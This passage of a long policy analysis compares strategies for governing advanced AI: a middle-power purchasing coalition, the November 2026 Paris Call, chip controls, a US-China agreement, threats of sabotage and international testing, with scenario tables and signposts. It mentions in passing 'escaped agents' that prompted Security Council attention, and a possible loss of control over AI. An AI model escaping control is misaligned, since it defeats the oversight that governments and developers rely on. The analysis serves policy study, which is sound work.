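American AI needs lithography machines and memory chips from Europe, Japan and South Korea, and Brookings researchers add optics, wafers and measuring equipment to the list. They advise against threatening to withhold these supplies, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. They hope mutual dependence will make both sides more careful.

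This is sensible advice, since a threat to withhold these goods would be hard to carry out. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the US government could also halt production. South Korea depends on American troops for its defense. The suppliers would also have to cut off American buyers together, because a country that acted alone would suffer most of the retaliation.

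Brookings proposes instead that the countries use their purchasing power:

1. **Choose the market.** They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and telecommunications, where it matters who controls the system and under whose laws. China is already too strong in ordinary factory robots, having installed 54 per cent of the world's new ones in 2024.
2. **Commit to buy.** Governments would make binding promises to buy such systems from one another's companies.
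3. **Use the orders to grow.** Guaranteed customers would help these companies borrow, and running the systems would give them data to improve their models.
4. **Share what needs scale.** Members would pool some computing power, testing and large training runs, while each kept control of how it used the results.

Japan has made a start with Noetra, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations to build AI models for robots and industry. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could restrict it. The whole effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that existing European and national funds could supply only tens of billions.

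The United States may also object. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter which said that countries in Pax Silica could not belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The immediate target was China's new organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing up to Pax Silica. But the draft did not name China, and Brookings points out that its wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had sent the letter.

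The Brookings plan would mainly protect middle powers from being cut off, as they were during the order on Fable 5. It would do less about the danger from AI itself, because systems built elsewhere, such as a hospital system in Osaka, do not make laboratories in California more careful. To reduce that danger, the coalition would have to ask for something in exchange for its components, land and electricity, such as the right to test American models before their release. Britain already tests some, which suggests the request is realistic.

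### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in person and by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government published a list the next day, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), that adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, which was on the first list.

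The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised whistleblowers a confidential way to report dangers. Both agreed to work on shared evaluation methods and rapid alerts about serious incidents. Including internal use is valuable because the EU's power over its market is least effective there.

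The Paris Call contains no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and it calls for outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Companies promised less on deadlines and limits than they had in Seoul, though their models had become far more capable. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

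The declaration could still lead to a firmer agreement. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wants to take international AI standards in 2027 to the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Tests that nine governments already used would be easier to propose there than tests not yet in use.

### Will agreement come gradually or after a disaster?

Chatham House doubts that steady diplomacy will produce real governance. Washington and Beijing are deadlocked, international bodies can't enforce much, companies know far more than regulators, and countries no longer agree on basic facts. It expects a lasting system to appear only after a crisis makes doing nothing more politically damaging than cooperating.

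Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School are more hopeful. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports that they analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the G20, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), covering a decade. They compared what each body wanted AI governance to achieve, regardless of the method it preferred. They counted two bodies with different rules as agreeing if the rules served the same purpose, which Turbov calls "functional equivalence".

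On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC wants officials to approve the use of AI in decisions beforehand, while ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI has affected a decision about them. Turbov treats both as ways to let people examine and challenge an AI system's decisions. By this standard, the bodies were converging on accountability, data protection, help for workers, security cooperation, and uses of AI in health and climate policy. He thinks this convergence will last longer than a negotiated deal because it doesn't depend on governments staying friendly.

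The finding is easy to overstate. Turbov does not explain how the researchers coded the documents, or how different two priorities had to be to count as a disagreement. With broad enough categories, almost any two AI policies will match. The bodies are also not independent. The United States belongs to six of the eight that Turbov names, and the G20 took its AI principles from the OECD. Most importantly, the shared priorities he lists do not include limits on frontier models, where the great powers' interests conflict most. Even complete agreement between ASEAN and the African Union on data protection, for example, might not affect which models OpenAI trains.

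Events in 2026 fit Chatham House's view better, though not perfectly. Escaped agents and hacked government systems brought AI to the Security Council and led to two declarations within two months, but not to binding limits. Supporters of the crisis theory can always reply that the crisis was not yet bad enough, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

The nuclear accident at Chernobyl shows how the two views can both be right. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that required them to warn each other of accidents whose effects might cross borders. The disaster created the political will to act, and governments could agree within five months because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines the year before. Those guidelines, the product of years of technical work, supplied the text. Governments did not adopt a convention on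 the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

Crises do not always help, though. Countries began negotiating a pandemic agreement in the second year of Covid-19 and adopted it only in May 2025, when the United States was leaving the World Health Organization. A frightened government may also act alone, as the US government did over Fable 5. If an AI disaster does bring countries together, a duty to report incidents could follow within months, especially if the signatories of the Paris Call have already agreed what counts as an incident. Limits on training would probably take longer and would still need American and Chinese consent.

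## Which strategies still work when several assumptions fail?

A single political failure can ruin any of the five strategies for making advanced AI safe, but for most such failures, at least one other strategy would keep most of its value. Two failures at once usually leave no strategy intact, and failures tend to occur together. Smaller measures that suit several strategies, such as independent testing and research on verification, are more likely to remain useful.

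### How others have tested AI strategies

Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the US government, argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that every confident AI policy depends on hidden assumptions. To expose them, they ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether it is hard to catch up with a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

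China races in four of the eight, and chip controls are clearly worth having in only two of those:

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten controls as far as anyone can enforce them | Almost useless if China has its own chips, otherwise a way to buy time |
| AI progress levels off | Still valuable for slowing China | Little benefit, and possibly harmful |

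Given the seven-month gap that Epoch AI measured, the real world falls somewhere between the two columns. Sullivan and Feldman also think a deal to hold back superintelligence would be fragile where catching up is hard, because a country that broke it might win everything. Where catching up is easy, both governments would have more reason to fear terrorists and rogue states, which might make a deal more viable. They advise policymakers to plan for the most likely world, protect themselves against the worst ones, and note which policies they could reverse.

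None of the essay's three questions is about the United States or its allies. The essay treats working with allies as a priority in nearly every world, so it assumes much of what the coalition strategy needs. It invites others to add questions, and adding two, whether the allies stay and whether American democracy holds, would increase the number of worlds from eight to 32.

RAND, which invented assumption-based planning, drew on it for a study of AGI. For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people, mostly AI experts, and wrote eight scenarios. The scenarios differ in how many actors develop AGI and whether it strengthens the United States, its adversaries or neither. In two of them, development stops. The team chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, so the number that end badly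 does not indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

The most hopeful scenario in Pavel and colleagues' paper is close to the coalition Dario Amodei wants. It requires the United States to stay ahead in research and talent, its allies to keep denying chips to China, and developers to make AGI reliable. It also assumes that a technical lead brings geopolitical power, which Pavel and colleagues say is unclear, since following closely behind might be enough.

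Both scenarios in which development stops are bleak. In one, an accident leads to a treaty with patchy inspections, and the United States and China secretly break it. In the other, China fears it is falling behind for good and cannot get the chips it needs, so it threatens Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor while under American economic sanctions. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because China has nuclear weapons and far more trade to lose. But it shows how chip controls could help cause a war that would wreck most other plans.

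If governments do not coordinate at all and AI takes over most AI research, a race between superpowers has three likely endings: one side dominates, everyone loses control of AI, or the side that is falling behind starts a war. A middle power that simply backs one superpower therefore needs its patron to win, to keep control of its AI and to avoid a major war. If the chances of these were 50, 70 and 80 per cent, the chance of all three would be 28 per cent. Even then, the middle power would have no defence against its patron.

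*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advises middle powers to concentrate on adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies, since they cannot win the race to build it. That works only if they can keep buying it, and the summary from the Foundation for American Innovation lists how to guarantee access as an open question. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches, including aligning with a superpower and specialising in one part of the supply chain. Specialising looks safer if the alliance splits, because Washington would still have a reason to deal with a country that makes something it needs.

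CFG's *AI Preparedness* comes closest to testing for a robust strategy, meaning one that still achieves much of its aim across many different futures, including those its authors did not expect. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, began with more than 40 policies for Europe and judged them against five futures:

- AI progress levels off.
- A few companies dominate.
- The United States and China race.
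- Governments cooperate after a serious incident or a credible warning.
- AI automates its own development.

Evaluators also scored each policy for urgency, difficulty and political prospects, and voted for their ten favourites. The 20 policies that remained include research on AI safety, a high-security data centre, partnerships with countries such as Britain and Japan, and inspection technology that Europe could offer to rivals.

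The method combines robustness with popularity among the evaluators, so a policy could pass partly because they liked it. A bigger problem is that the package is not robust, even if the individual policies are. CFG warns governments not to pick and choose, because missing parts would undermine the whole. If each of the 20 policies independently had a 90 per cent chance of adoption, the chance of Europe adopting all of them would be only 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). CFG itself rates the political prospects of the first policy, a unified capital market, as low.

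### Five strategies against five failures

The table below compares the five strategies, which these studies do not do. Its entries are judgements based on each strategy's record, and others could reasonably judge differently. "Most", "some" and "little" describe how much of a strategy's original value would remain, so a strategy whose value was doubtful to begin with can still get a high rating.

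| | The alliance splits | US democracy weakens | China draws level | US-China talks collapse | War over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Little: an American lead without partners | Some: a lead, but no believable promise to share power | Little: joint defence against hackers, but no time to spare for safety | Most: but no agreed way to end the contest | Some: perhaps closer allies, with few new chips |
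| Control of chips and models | Some: only what American companies control alone | Most: but a president could bargain them away or use them against critics | Some if China copies models, little if it makes its own chips | Most: controls would probably tighten | Little: the main factories stop for everyone |
| US-China agreement | Some: a deal that suppliers may not help to enforce | Some: a deal that is harder to check | Most: equal limits become easier to accept | Little: research on inspections | Little: nothing until the fighting ends |
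| Threat of sabotage | Most: it never needed allies | Some: it depends on fewer people's caution | Most: even a short delay would matter | Some: the threat, with more false alarms | Little: sabotage becomes part of the war |
| International bodies and middle powers | Some: more reason to act, but less access to American models | Most: outside testing becomes more valuable | Some: tests and alerts, with little hold over Chinese companies | Some: tests, alerts and go-betweens | Little: alerts among countries that are not fighting |

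**If China draws level**, a freeze and sabotage may both work better than they do now. A freeze is easier to accept when it leaves neither side behind, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I only after the Soviets had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. Sabotage becomes more effective because delaying one country by even six weeks would put the other ahead. But both countries might be close to superintelligence by then, so each would have less time to notice what the other was doing.

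**If American democracy weakens**, an agreement with China is still possible, since autocracies can make deals too. A president who controlled Congress might find it easier to sign one, but could abandon it just as easily. The treaty would also need many more inspectors in the United States if American reporters and whistleblowers stopped speaking out.

If talks between Washington and Beijing collapse, other countries could carry messages between them and check their claims. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technically capable middle powers can gain influence when the great powers cannot verify each other's AI. For example, a middle power could certify a test result that neither government would accept from the other. This assumes that both governments see it as neutral, which would be difficult to achieve for a country that hosts American troops or depends on Chinese trade.

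A war over Taiwan could lengthen the American lead. With TSMC's factories idle, computing power would largely stop growing, and AI would improve mainly through better methods, at perhaps threefold a year instead of twelvefold. A fivefold advantage in chips would then give a lead of about 18 months rather than eight (ln 5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.46 years). The coalition would have the time it wanted, but would not want to spend it on safety during a war. China's own chip factories would shrink the advantage if they kept running.

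No strategy keeps most of its value in more than two columns. If we score each strategy under a pair of failures by the worse of its two entries, then in eight of the ten possible pairs no strategy keeps most of its value. The exceptions are the threat of sabotage, which keeps most of its value if the alliance splits and China draws level, and control of chips and models, which does so if American democracy weakens and talks collapse.

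Those two strategies also complement each other best. For every failure except war, one or the other keeps most of its value, because neither needs much goodwill. But a strategy can hold up well in the table without making AI safe. Chip controls have gained only months, and nobody knows whether the threat of sabotage would work. Using both would also put heavy pressure on China, by denying it chips and threatening its projects, and could provoke a war over Taiwan, in which both strategies would fail.

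### Why failures come together

A coalition, chip controls and international bodies all depend on the United States and its allies getting along, so supporting all three at once doesn't spread the risk of a serious break between these countries. Such a break could keep countries out of the coalition, lead the Netherlands or Japan to sell more chipmaking machines to China, and end foreign testers' access to American models.

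Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance of a break. If it happens, each of the three strategies has an 80 per cent chance of failing, and otherwise each has a 15 per cent chance. Each then fails about 31 per cent of the time. If the three were independent, all of them would fail together only 3 per cent of the time (0.31³). With the shared cause, they do so 13 per cent of the time:

*0.25 × 0.8³ + 0.75 × 0.15³ ≈ 0.13*

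The numbers are invented, but any shared cause has this effect. A third strategy that relies on the same alliance adds much less protection than it seems to.

The break could start in several ways. If American democracy weakened, for instance, allies would be less confident that the next president would keep the last one's promises. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop of experts from universities, companies and civil society, reports that countries often do not consider the United States a credible long-term partner. They saw the order on Fable 5 mainly as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" for AI, and paid less attention to the model's dangers. The order may therefore have weakened both the coalition and the international bodies, because both need other countries to worry about catastrophic risks as well as about being cut off.

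Trouble between the United States and China could also disrupt wider agreements. Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations survey that closed in June 2026. More than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. The largest group thought a binding multilateral agreement would most likely grow out of one between Washington and Beijing, and 53 per cent thought a conflict between the two would fragment governance further. Most respondents lived in North America, so the survey may overstate how much depends on Washington. But if the respondents are right, international bodies are a poor fallback if US-China talks collapse, because broader rules would stall too.

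A dispute over Taiwan can set off the same sequence. China could suspend the AI dialogue over American arms sales to the island, as it did with nuclear talks. The two governments would then have fewer ways to calm a crisis over Taiwan.

### Where the strategies get in each other's way

Racing for a lead can make an agreement harder to reach. A country trying to get ahead hides its progress and denies its rival chips, which gives the rival more reason to expect cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models this rivalry using game theory. In the simplest version, both countries would grow most by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the option of a first strike makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when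 the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

Root's result depends on the payoffs he chose, and repeated play often helps cooperation in other models. Still, his result fits the recent history of the talks. Amodei and the Chinese journal Qiushi both became more interested in limits as they became more worried about losing control of AI.

The prospect of an agreement can also weaken support for controls. If Washington seems likely to lift them soon, a Dutch company has less reason to give up Chinese sales in the meantime. But controls don't always prevent talks, since Trump and Xi discussed military AI in the same week that Washington tightened its controls on rented chips.

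Supporters of a lead reply that it is what gets a rival to negotiate, because a country will not accept limits while it expects to win. They have a good precedent in NATO's 1979 decision to put new American missiles in Europe while offering talks on removing them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived in 1983, but it returned in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. However, Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered at least as much, and it had little to do with the missiles.

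A lead also makes the country ahead less willing to bargain. Suppose equal limits are worth 60 to each country. If neither is ahead and going without a deal is worth 50 to each, both will sign. If the United States pulls ahead, going without a deal might be worth 65 to it and only 30 to China. China would then want a deal more, but the United States would reject equal limits. Terms worth 75 to the United States and 45 to China would suit both, provided that China's leaders could accept a visibly unequal treaty. That would be hard for them, because the Communist Party teaches that unequal treaties with foreign powers caused much of China's past humiliation.

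A lead can help produce a deal if the leader intends to trade some of it away. Chip controls suit this well because a government can lift them in stages as inspections begin. The US government has already traded them once, but in return for rare earths rather than limits on AI. A public offer to lift specific controls in exchange for specific inspections would better test whether the lead has any bargaining value.

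Strategies also conflict in other ways. For example, better security at data centres can weaken the threat of sabotage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that governments cannot resolve the tension between rivalry and coordination, so they will have to manage it.

### Measures that help in most cases

Governments can do some useful things without knowing which assumptions will hold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends preparing for inconvenient futures, because the tools developed for them often work in easier futures too. Five measures look worthwhile in most columns of the table, though each depends on assumptions of its own.

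**Channels for reporting incidents** help whether the two powers are negotiating or barely speaking, and allies need them too. They assume that somebody will answer and tell the truth, but China's defence minister declined to take a call during the balloon crisis of 2023. Regular practice would help a little. Operators in Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour, so each side at least knew that it worked.

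**Securing models against theft** protects an American lead, but it would also support a treaty, because a stolen model could reach countries that had not signed. It depends on the people guarding a model being the ones who should have it. If American democracy failed, the same security would protect whoever had taken power. Security also does little to prevent distillation.

**Research on verification** takes years and can begin before anyone wants a treaty, so waiting for talks to succeed would waste time. Its usefulness depends on both governments eventually wanting limits and trusting the equipment. Engineers from a third country could build some of it, as CFG suggests for Europe, but Chinese and American engineers would still have to examine it for hidden flaws.

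**Independent testing** is valuable to a coalition, a treaty organisation or a worried government acting alone. Testers need access to models before companies use them widely, even internally, and somebody must be willing to act on a bad result. Testers in several countries would be harder to silence than testers in one.

**Limits on who may direct powerful AI** matter most if American democracy weakens or a war begins, when a president might claim emergency powers. For example, a law could require several officials to approve any change to a military AI system's instructions. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also proposes that a national AI project prepare for an attempt by its own members to seize power. This assumes that people adopt the limits while they can still refuse an order, so this measure is the most urgent of the five.

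Of the five failures, war also does the most damage to the strategies on this list. Inspectors would leave, and governments would probably suspend many limits. Measures that make war less likely protect all the others, so they are worth more than the table shows.

### What to watch, and what to prepare

Signposts are most useful when they have dates. Some of the dates below mark fixed events, and the others are arbitrary checkpoints. The three-month threshold for China is also arbitrary.

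| Failure | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| The alliance splits | 17 February 2027: allied governments refuse to help enforce the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. At any time: Washington cuts allies off from another model | Contracts that guarantee allies access to frontier AI in return for hosting data centres |
| US democracy weakens | From 3 January 2027: officials ignore the new Congress's subpoenas or spending laws. 20 January 2029: a president who has lost or reached the end of his term does not leave | Limits on who may direct powerful AI, in force before the election of November 2028 |
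| China draws level | End of 2027: the gap on Epoch's index has stayed below three months all year. 2028: a Chinese EUV machine produces working chips | More spending on defence against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and a draft treaty with equal limits |
| US-China talks collapse | 30 June 2027: the AI dialogue has not met, and nobody has said who staffs the incident channel | A third country that both sides accept as a go-between, and lists of large data centres that each government publishes on its own |
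| War over Taiwan | Around Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028: Chinese ships begin to stop and inspect cargo bound for the island | Chip factories elsewhere, and an agreed plan for sharing scarce chips among allies |

Forethought suggests the hedge for the allies and points out that it would also help AI companies by strengthening their position against the US government. The hedge works only for countries with something to offer. Stanford FSI adds that such leverage may work only once, because a company or government that gives in to a threat will then look for other suppliers.

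Some of these hedges could backfire. Chip factories outside Taiwan would reduce the disruption from a war, but they would also give other countries less reason to prevent one. It is probably safest to strengthen Taiwan's defences while building them, so that the island does not become easier to attack as other countries come to depend on it less. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first. That may be prudent, but if Beijing discovered the preparations, it would have another reason to keep inspectors out.

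Governments should also decide beforehand what they will do when a signpost appears. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which players advised the US government after the arrival of AGI. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Officials should find out whether they disagree about this before a crisis. It is also easy to explain a signpost away, as Henry Rowen did with China's township elections.
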